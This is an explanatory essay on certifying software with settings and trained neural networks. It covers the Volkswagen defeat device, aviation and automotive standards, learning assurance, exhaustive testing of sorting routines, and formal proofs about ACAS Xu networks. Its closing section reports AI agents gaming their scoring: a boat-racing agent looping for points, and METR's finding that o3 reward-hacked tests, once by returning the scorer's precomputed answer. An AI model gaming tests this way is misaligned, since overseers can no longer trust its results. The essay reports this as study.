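A diesel engine can feed some of its exhaust back into the cylinders, which cools the combustion and produces less nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant. This can also clog the engine with soot, so carmakers have a legitimate reason to reduce it in some conditions. Software that changes a car's emissions while it drives is common and not illegal in itself, as Scientific American pointed out when the scandal broke in 2015. The relevant rule can be very short:

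if A < outside temperature < B, recirculate fully; otherwise, recirculate less

If A is −20 and B is 45 degrees Celsius, the rule protects the engine in extreme weather. If A is 15 and B is 33, the car runs cleanest on mild days and pollutes more through most of a northern European winter. The European laboratory test took place at 20 to 30 degrees, so a car with either pair of settings would recirculate fully throughout the test. The code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who read only the code would find nothing wrong.

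The software that started the scandal was more elaborate. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the software of engine control units that Bosch had made for Volkswagen and Fiat. Volkswagen's version checked the distance the car had travelled and the time since it started against stored curves that matched the official test. As long as the car stayed between the curves, the engine ran in its cleaner mode. The curves were data, so a carmaker could change them without changing the program. Carmakers switched on the code in Bosch's unit by entering particular parameters, as UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* explains. Contag and colleagues examined about 900 versions of the software, and in more than 400 of them they found a potential *defeat device*, a function that weakens emission controls in normal driving.

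After the scandal, Volkswagen issued an update to remove the test recognition, and the German vehicle authority approved it. The updated software fully recirculated exhaust only between 15 and 33 degrees and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether this was lawful, and on 14 July 2022 the court ruled in three cases that software with these limits is a defeat device. Drivers in the EU often encounter temperatures below 15 degrees and roads above 1,000 metres, so the software weakened the emission controls in normal use.

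EU law makes an exception for devices that protect the engine, but the court read it narrowly. The device must be strictly necessary to prevent sudden damage serious enough to endanger people while the car is being driven. Even then, it is unlawful if it would have to run for most of the year under normal driving conditions. The court also held that it makes no difference whether the device was installed at the factory or added in a later update. The test depends on how the settings affect the car in normal driving, so calling a change "calibration" does not help the carmaker.

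German prosecutors fined both Volkswagen and Bosch for failing to supervise their staff. In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen 1 billion euros, of which 5 million was a penalty and 995 million took away its profits from the offence. In May 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch 90 million euros, of which 2 million was a penalty and 88 million was for profits. Most of the difference between the two fines comes from the profits. The Stuttgart prosecutors found that Bosch had supplied about 17 million control units to various carmakers since 2008, some with unlawful functions in their software, and that the carmakers' employees had taken the initiative in adding and shaping those functions.

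I think it was right to penalise both companies. Volkswagen's engineers chose the values, and nobody else was in a better position to know what the cars would do on the road. But Bosch wrote functions that could recognise a test, and a supplier can ask why a customer wants such a function. A supplier of a general temperature rule like the one above has a better excuse, since almost every use of the rule is legitimate and the supplier would have to see the customer's values to know that anything was wrong.

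Individual responsibility took longer to settle. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel development was sentenced to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. The verdicts could still be appealed.

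Better records would have helped investigators only partly. A calibration history in ASAM's format could show who declared the values 15 and 33 finished, but the format doesn't require anyone to record that the official test takes place between 20 and 30 degrees.

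## How do engineering standards treat settings, and how do they treat trained components?

Safety standards have rules for values set after the software is finished. These rules work for a gain or a correction table but not for the weights of a neural network, so the aviation and car industries are writing separate rules for trained components.

### Settings that arrive after approval

Aviation engineers show that software is fit to fly by following DO-178C, a standard that the FAA and its European counterpart accept. They first sort the software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Higher levels require more evidence.

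In DO-178C, a file of settings is a *parameter data item*. Its values change what a program does without changing the code, and engineers manage it separately from the program. They have to show that each file is correct and complete, which is difficult if the file is still empty when the authority approves the software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) explains how companies deal with this. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European organisations that publish DO-178C. Its paper collects cases from industry but is not official guidance.

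For example, the computer that controls a jet engine measures the surrounding air pressure to work out how much fuel the engine needs. Its software is level A, and a sensor error can make the engine flame out. Each sensor needs its own calibration for temperature and pressure, so each computer stores a correction map for its sensor.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Software and hardware engineers | Fix the size of the map and the range of permitted values, and make sure the range covers the corrections that real sensors will need |
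| Software testing | Software engineers | Load one or several sample maps and verify that the program handles them |
| Certification | The aviation authority | Reviews the program, the limits on the map, and the plan for filling and checking maps in the factory |
| Manufacture | The manufacturer | Calibrates the individual sensor, loads its map, and checks the result in the acceptance test |

During certification, nobody sees the map that a particular engine will fly with. Because hundreds or thousands of maps are possible, engineers leave them out of the index of approved software files, and the factory keeps their values as manufacturing data rather than design data.

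The arrangement works because a technician can measure the correct value for every entry in the map. Suppose the sensor reads 98.6 kilopascals when an accurate gauge beside it reads 100, so the correct entry is +1.4. If the designers permit corrections of up to 5 kilopascals in either direction, an incorrect entry of +4.1 would pass the range check, but the acceptance test can catch it.

Even ordinary settings need more than a range check. The forum describes a flight control system that needs *rigging data*, values calculated for each aircraft as it is built. The program usually rejects impossible values, but a wrong value inside the valid range could still affect safety. Typically the supplier of the flight control system generates the data and the aircraft manufacturer is responsible for verifying it, so an investigator who finds a wrong value knows who should have caught it.

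DO-178C lets engineers verify a parameter file separately from the program only if they have shown that the program correctly handles every file with the permitted structure and attributes, and that it copes with files that break those limits. They must also be able to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. This is close to the whole-range argument for the cart's gain, but adds a separate check that each file holds the right values for its machine.

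### Calibration in cars, and languages with limited freedom

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, covers settings in an annex to part 6, on software. *Configuration data* controls the software build, for example which functions it includes. *Calibration data* supplies values after the build, such as an engine's idle speed or a code for left-hand or right-hand steering. Engineers have to specify the valid values, units, purpose and any known dependencies between values. They also have to protect safety-related data against accidental changes, for example with a checksum, a number computed from the file and recomputed later to detect changes.

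The annex allows engineers to verify a product in two ways. They can verify the program for the whole permitted range and then show that the chosen values lie within it, or they can check that the values are permitted and then verify the program with exactly those values loaded. On the cart, an engineer could prove once that every K up to some limit is safe, or could test the cart with K at 2 and repeat the tests whenever K changes.

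None of this would have stopped Volkswagen, because ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and the temperature limits of 15 and 33 degrees worked as the engineers intended.

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Other standards in that family sort software by how much freedom a language gives the user. IEC 61511, which covers chemical plants and similar sites, has three categories. With a *fixed program language*, the user can adjust only a few parameters, such as the alarm level on a pressure transmitter. A *limited variability language* lets the user combine ready-made functions, for example in the ladder diagrams that plant engineers draw. A *full variability language*, such as C, lets a programmer write almost anything. Anyone who uses one to write a plant's safety functions has to follow the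 stricter software rules of IEC 61508.

These categories rest on the idea that a person with less freedom can make fewer kinds of mistake. That works when the freedom comes from the language. A file of network weights can express almost as much as a program in C, even though it resembles the most restricted category because it only fills fixed slots with numbers. A large enough network of the cart's kind can approximate any continuous rule for turning two readings into a speed, as closely as anyone likes over a limited range. ISO 26262 excludes executable code from calibration data, and a weight file formally satisfies that exclusion while doing much of what code would otherwise do.

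For other reasons, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at all but the lowest of its four safety levels.

### Sending the weights down the same route

The cart's first network has 65 weights. Suppose its engineers treat them as parameter data. They declare that every weight must lie between −2 and 2, and write a loader that rejects any file with a weight outside that range or a wrong checksum. So far this works as it does for the pressure map.

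But the range is useless as a safety limit. One file that passes sets 14 of the 16 intermediate units to zero and uses the other two to compute

speed = 2 × max(0, target − measured) − 2 × max(0, measured − target)

Here max(0, …) means that a negative result becomes zero. At most one of the two terms is above zero at a time, so this is the one-line formula with K = 2, and the cart stops at the mark. If the 2 and the −2 at the output are swapped, the file still contains the same 65 numbers, each within its range, but the cart accelerates away from the mark.

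In this example, the engineers could prevent the fault by requiring the first output weight to be positive and the second to be negative. They can write that rule only because they know what the two units are for. After training, nobody knows what any of the sixteen units is for, and no gauge in the factory shows what the thirty-first weight should be.

Checking the tool that fills the file doesn't solve the problem either. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a company that uses a tool to fill a parameter file and doesn't verify the file must *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that it can be trusted. A training program is such a tool, but even an optimiser that works perfectly will return a dangerous controller if the objective leaves out the danger, as with the cart that spills its beakers.

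Engineers can still store weights as parameter data. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a network whose trained weights form a parameter data item with its own checksum, separate from the code that does the arithmetic. The weights are also part of the *low-level requirements*, the detailed design that the code implements. Engineers can therefore check that the onboard computer calculates exactly what the weights specify. The project relies on ED-324, a further standard for machine learning that is still in draft, to establish that the weights themselves are right.

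So weights can be stored in the kind of file that DO-178C provides for settings, but they lose its main advantage. A factory can load a new pressure map into each engine without reopening the software's approval, because that approval covered the whole permitted range. With a newly trained network, engineers have to verify that particular file, which is the second route in ISO 26262 and the only one open to them.

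### Why the usual checks find nothing

DO-178C has two checks for finding code that nobody asked for. For *traceability*, engineers link each piece of code to a detailed requirement, and each detailed requirement to something the aircraft needs. For *structural coverage*, they run requirements-based tests and record which code ran. At level C every statement has to run, and at level B every decision also has to evaluate to both true and false. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

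Volkswagen's temperature rule shows why coverage is useful. If the only requirement were to recirculate exhaust fully at 20 to 30 degrees, the tests would never run the line that reduces recirculation. The coverage report would show that the line had not been run, and somebody would have to explain why it was there.

A network that had learned the same behaviour would have no such line. The program for the cart's network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. One pair of readings runs every statement, and with sixteen units it will usually produce both positive and negative results. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network. Traceability also fails, as Cofer (2023) pointed out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*,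 because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that an engineer could trace to specific requirements.

These failures matter less at level D, where DO-178C does not require structural coverage or checks of the detailed design. Cofer describes level D software as a "black box" that engineers test against its requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, relied on these lighter requirements for a hypothetical system that reads airport signs aloud to a taxiing pilot. The pilot can still see the signs, so a malfunction would have little effect on safety.

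The team needed a substitute for detailed requirements and chose the training data. They reviewed the images for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the written requirements, such as recognising signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. The final dataset had 500 flight-simulator images of four airports in different weather and at different times of day. The team used 55% of these images for training, and also tested the network on about 50 real frames from online cockpit videos. The required average precision was 95%, and the network exceeded 99% on the simulated images set aside for validation.

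Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer who follows their process can meet the level D objectives under the existing standard. That seems right, but only because the standard requires little at level D. They would put the same network at level C if it could brake the aircraft when it saw a "do not enter" sign, and at level B or A if it steered an aircraft without a pilot. The engineers would then have to explain much more of the network, even though it would be no harder to understand.

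### Learning assurance

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), argues that existing standards assume a design made "by humans for humans", with source code that engineers can trace to functional requirements. In machine learning, the "low level design developed by the machine" has no such direct link. The committee therefore treats training as design, so the weights cannot be treated as just another table of calibration values.

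Its draft standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, replaces the missing link with *learning assurance*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same term, and Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition. EASA defines learning assurance as all planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. These actions must also give adequate confidence that the component is robust and *generalises*, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data.

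For the cart, an engineer would first list the conditions the network must work in, such as loads of up to 20 kilograms on a dry, level rail. They would then specify the training data needed, show that it covers those conditions, and test the finished network on separate data. EASA's guidance also calls for a measurable bound on how much worse the network may do on new inputs, and for evidence that the version on the cart's small processor behaves like the trained original. An auditor must be able to use the records to trace any version of the network back through its training run to the raw data.

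Engineers also have to define where these new rules apply. The draft applies them to a *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run, assured as a single unit. In the cart whose network may only choose a gain between 0.1 and 1.3, the constituent would be the network and whatever prepares its inputs. The formula and the line of code that enforces the limits could stay outside it, under ordinary software rules. The more engineers can base the safety argument on that ordinary code, the less they have to rely on evidence about training.

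As the committee described the draft in August 2025, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before use. Developers won't be able to use it for a component that the hazard assessment puts above level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

The cart's network would not qualify, because it was trained on a score rather than on known right answers. *RAPTOR*'s drone controller is harder to classify, because its teacher networks supplied answers but had themselves learned by trial and error.

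The standard is also late. The committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot in 2025 and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to set out industry practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment, but lists it among standards still in development. In October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

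The limits do not appear to have loosened since then. The committee planned to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in a second issue of the standard. EUROCAE now lists a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard would need to cover it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, in which regulators take part, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

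### What the regulators are doing

EASA is writing its own rules at the same time, partly because European law requires it to. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, so it is broader than the first issue of ED-324. The proposal prepares for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

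EASA's less formal guidance has gone further. In June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper for comment. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds coverage of reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also explores Level 3, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent during the operation. EASA calls this exploration, so developers can't take it as a promise of approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components below level B that developers trained offline by supervised learning.

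The FAA has started from individual products instead. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and agreed in writing with the FAA on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The paper that reports this agreement describes the project as a success, but Cofer, who co-wrote it, works for Collins.

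Two FAA research reports from mid-2026 go beyond these low-risk cases. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines *run-time assurance*, in which a separate system monitors the AI during operation and can intervene.

The other report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), works out how engineers might argue that a neural network is safe enough for level A. Its hypothetical system uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after landing. The report does not state FAA policy, and the team chose level A to make the exercise demanding.

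Engineers would argue that the component has three properties, rather than follow a fixed list of activities. *Intent* means that its requirements capture what people want from it, and *correctness* means that it meets those requirements. *Innocuity* means that any part that isn't required does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity caused the most trouble, because nobody can tell which requirement a given part of a neural network serves. Paul and colleagues therefore assess the component as a whole. They ask engineers to list every way it could contribute to a hazard, and then to prevent each one through requirements on the component or on whatever receives its output. One requirement is that the training data include all known harmless variations in the input that could affect the result. Another is that the flight management system report a failure when the position estimates from three separate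 networks disagree.

This gives engineers something definite to do, but they have to prove that the list is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard for a system operating in the real world. The three networks also protect the aircraft only if they don't all make the same mistake.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which takes less international agreement than a full ISO standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component, analyse how gaps in the data could cause harm, and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike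 in aviation, there is no limit on how critical the component can be, and developers must justify their own performance thresholds.

### Is a record of the training good enough?

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft of ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model instead of evaluating the model they deploy. The agency wants requirements and evidence about the finished model. It has described six characteristics, including the expected error, the statistical confidence, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. On the cart, an engineer would have to measure how much the speed command changes when the position reading is off by a millimetre, whatever the training records show.

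Training records are also weaker than traceability because they don't give reasons for a network's behavior, and better measurement doesn't fix this. An inspector who traces a line of code to a requirement learns the reason for the line and can dispute it. Tracing a weight file to a dataset shows only how the network was trained. After an accident, it can be useful to learn that the cart never trained with a heavy load, but that doesn't explain why the network brakes when it does.

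SAE International and EUROCAE defended the draft at the FAA meeting in August 2025, though not in direct response to these criticisms. The committee argued that the process doesn't stand alone, because engineers set requirements for the whole system that govern the model's performance and the quality of the data. The ban on learning during operation and the ceiling at level C limit the damage if the evidence proves weaker than expected. The committee also describes its approach as performance-based, and holds that a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

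In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gave a different reason for examining the process. It argued that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. A test score covers only the conditions the testers sampled, so it matters whether the developers also missed some conditions when they collected the training data. On this view, the FAA needs the training records to interpret its own measurements.

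Traceability is also easy to overrate, because an engineer can trace every line of a program to a dangerous requirement. For example, the 2.5-degree limit on MCAS was a deliberate choice, and with perfect traceability an inspector would have found the reason for it.

The limit on criticality is probably the committee's best protection, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But it depends on people judging the hazard correctly before they choose the method. Boeing's "Major" rating for an unintended MCAS movement corresponds to level C, so on that rating alone a trained version of MCAS would have been within the limit.

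## How can a design be verified when nobody can say why it works?

Engineers can sometimes check a design completely without knowing why it works. To do this, they need a specification that states everything they want and a way to cover every case that can arise in use. They can have both for a design that sorts five numbers, but neither for one that moves a cart along a rail near people. For the cart, they have to rely on testing a sample of cases, partial proofs and whatever they can work out afterwards about why the design works.

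### Checking every case

In *Search versus design*, Flint imagines needing a program that sorts whole numbers, in a setting where one wrong output would kill people. He could train a neural network under ideal conditions, since he knows exactly what a sorted list is and can generate as many examples as he likes. But even if the network passed every test, Flint would not trust it, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and the network might fail beyond them. He would go through the network layer by layer, write down what each piece does, and try to show that the whole network sorts correctly.

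Three years later, a search did produce sorting routines that people trust. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that builds a routine one processor instruction at a time. It earns reward for correct outputs and for short or fast programs. For sorting five numbers, it found a routine of 42 instructions, where the best human version had 46. A standard C++ library now includes AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers, and the team estimates that they run trillions of times a day.

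These routines are much easier to check than Flint's network. The routine for five numbers never receives a longer list. It only compares and moves numbers, so it treats 7, 3, 9, 1, 5 exactly as it treats 70, 30, 90, 10, 50. Five different numbers can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so 120 tests cover every such list. If some of the numbers may be equal, 541 tests are needed, according to the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues.

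Such a count is easy to get wrong. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) argues that the 120 orders are enough for its routines even when numbers can be equal. But the instructions it allows permit a routine for two numbers that saves copies, clears both output slots, and refills them only if one number is larger than the other. This routine sorts every pair of different numbers but returns two zeros for 5 and 5.

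Mankowitz and colleagues found a similar problem. Traditional sorting networks consist of steps that compare two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. By a classic theorem, such a network sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. For eight numbers, that means 256 tests instead of 545,835. AlphaDev's programs compare and move in separate instructions, so the theorem does not hold for them. Mankowitz and colleagues gave a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that the shorter test is enough for programs that meet an extra condition. People can therefore verify a routine without explaining why it works, as long as they have an argument that the tests cover every case.

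The same team's broader claim, that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers, was wrong. They had reported a brute-force proof covering roughly 10^32 programs. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published one program with 14 instructions and another with 15. The 15-instruction program uses arithmetic and a small lookup table, which AlphaDev's compare, move and jump instructions don't include, so the proof probably holds only for that restricted set. This doesn't affect whether AlphaDev's routines sort correctly.

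Whether a routine is correct doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Ullrich and Hack used an ordinary notebook computer to find routines like AlphaDev's about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev did, by systematically enumerating programs and discarding hopeless ones. An inspector could run the same tests on their routines, on AlphaDev's, or on one a student wrote by hand.

For longer lists, testing every order is impossible, since 1,024 different numbers have about 10^2,640 orders, but a proof can still cover them all. The sorting library djbsort (2026) comes with tools that produce such a proof for a chosen list length, and their running time is still practical for 1,024 numbers. The tools rewrite the compiled program as a sequence of "smaller of two" and "larger of two" operations, and djbsort's verifier then proves that this sequence correctly sorts every possible input of that length.

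A machine-checked proof, like an exhaustive test, can verify a design regardless of who or what produced it. The checker is a program that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so a proof found by search has to meet the same standard as one from a mathematician. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes how a colleague's scepticism about an informal, computer-generated proof led a team to write a checker and prove it correct. The checker confirmed the earlier results on how small sorting networks can be. A faster version later confirmed that the smallest network for nine inputs has 25 compare-and-swap steps.

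People still have to write the statement that the proof establishes. For sorting, it must require that the output be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. If somebody forgets the second requirement, a program that always returns five zeros will pass every test, and a checker will accept a proof that it is correct.

### How much a clean test record proves

Nobody can list every situation a cart or an aircraft will meet, so engineers test a sample. Suppose the cart with the trained network completes 300 runs without hitting anything. If each run has a chance p of failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1% this is about 4.9%, so a cart with that failure rate would probably have failed at least once.

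To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set the chance of n clean runs to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say the most frequently quoted target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They consider it reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But demonstrating it by the rule of three would take three billion hours without a failure, which is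 about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches the same conclusion from the formula for the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n. It also considers whether engineers could establish reliability faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, it would need 23 fixes to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

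The rule of three also depends on assumptions that a real test can easily break. The trials have to be independent. A simulated cart that starts from the same place with the same load does the same thing every time, so 300 repeats amount to one trial. The failure rate has to stay constant, which it won't if the rail wears. And the tests have to represent real use. Three hundred runs on a dry rail give no upper bound on the cart's failure rate on a wet one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) makes a match between the inputs in service and the distribution that the developers identified from the requirements an essential prerequisite for neural networks in aviation.

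Search can also make test results misleading. Suppose a program tries 1,000 controllers, each of which fails once in 100 runs on average, and keeps those that complete 300 clean runs. About 49 will pass by luck, and their records will seem to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The rule applies only to a controller chosen before the runs began. Engineers therefore need fresh runs after the search ends, and they must not keep searching and retesting until a controller passes.

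Both papers from 1993 are about software that people wrote, so the limit applies to hand-made designs too. Littlewood and Strigini also considered arguments from good engineering practice, and concluded that no combination of the available evidence could establish such extreme reliability for complex software. A design rationale does, however, give a reason to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones. An engineer who has seen the one-line formula bring the cart in from 30 centimetres knows roughly what it will do from 31. Knowing the same about a network takes more tests or a proof.

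Learning assurance doesn't settle how many tests engineers need. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that the makers of a learned aircraft component should collect, but doesn't specify how much would be enough.

### Proving part of what people want: ACAS X and Reluplex

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. In its planned successor, ACAS X, a computer works out the decision logic. Engineers model how aircraft move and how sensors err, and they assign penalties to outcomes they want to avoid, such as collisions and unnecessary alerts. The computer then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every situation by *dynamic programming*, working backwards from the end of an encounter. For the final second, the penalty for each situation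 is known. For the second before that, the computer averages the penalties of what could happen next under each possible piece of advice, and stores the advice with the lowest average along with that average. It repeats this for earlier and earlier seconds.

People tune a system like ACAS X by setting penalties for different outcomes. In a simplified version, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for a needless turn. The system's table will then advise a turn whenever turning lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If the engineers double the collision penalty, the system will advise turns more often. Nobody picks the individual entries in the table, but anyone with the model and the penalties can repeat the calculation and explain why a particular entry is "turn left". ACAS X therefore has a design rationale, though its quality depends on the model and the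 penalties.

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises horizontal turns. Its table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 intermediate units that replace negative results with zero, as in the cart's network. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

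Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the rule of three would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below two per million encounters of the simulated kind. The networks also give an answer for every point between the simulated ones, and any of those answers could be wrong.

Katz and colleagues therefore looked for proofs. Each unit either passes its value on or returns zero. If the state of every unit is known, the network reduces to linear formulas, and a standard method called simplex can determine whether any input breaks a given rule. However, 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, too many to try. Reluplex, the team's program, starts with a trial solution in which some units' outputs may not match their inputs, and repairs it step by step. It splits the problem into two cases, one for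 each state of a unit, only when repairs to that unit keep failing. Often, after it had split on about 10% of the units, each of the rest could be in only one state. If the program finds no input that breaks the rule, the rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

The cart's sixteen-unit network is small enough to show what such a proof involves. Each unit switches between zero and non-zero along a straight line in the plane of the two readings. Sixteen lines cut a plane into at most 137 pieces. Within each piece the speed command is a linear formula, so its highest and lowest values lie at the corners. An engineer could check the corners to prove that the command points towards the mark whenever the cart is more than a centimetre away. That would rule out the file with swapped weights that sends the cart the wrong way. It would not prove that the cart stops in time, which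 depends on the motor and on many commands in a row.

For the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues tested ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
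| If it is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option | False for 35 networks, proved for 1 |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | Out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

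The broken rule about "weak left" exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other rule failed on 35 networks because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so an earlier alert can persist even when the other aircraft is far away. The developers had to decide whether they wanted this behaviour, and they judged that it was acceptable and the specification was at fault.

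The method has limits even for networks this small. Checking the rule with four timeouts took more than four and a half days of computing for the 41 networks on which the check succeeded. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic to save time, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its results are guaranteed. Even proving all ten rules about individual pieces of advice wouldn't prove that two aircraft will miss each other.

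*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the method to verify convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But systems that use cameras are harder to verify, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers can prove that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer, but this is a weaker result and doesn't show that the answer was right. Katz and colleagues tested one aircraft network this way at five sample points. At one of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the inputs could alter the network's advice, but found a change of at most 0.05 that did.

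### When the score only stands in for the goal

A search optimises what people can measure, which is often only a substitute for what they want. AlphaDev's developers wanted fast routines, but timing every candidate on a real processor is slow, so they first used the number of instructions instead. This worked very well for routines that always sort the same number of items. For routines that sort three numbers, the correlation between length and running time was 1.00 after rounding. For routines that accept up to five numbers and take different paths depending on how many they receive, Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. A search for short programs would have tended to favour slower ones, so the team rewarded measured speed for these routines.

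A well-known example of a bad substitute comes from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the objective. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the designers had assumed this would encourage racing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent's average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

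AI agents that write software can also exploit the tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. On a larger collection of mostly software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR wasn't sure why the rates differed, but suggested that it might be because o3 could usually read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one attempt to make a program faster, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed.

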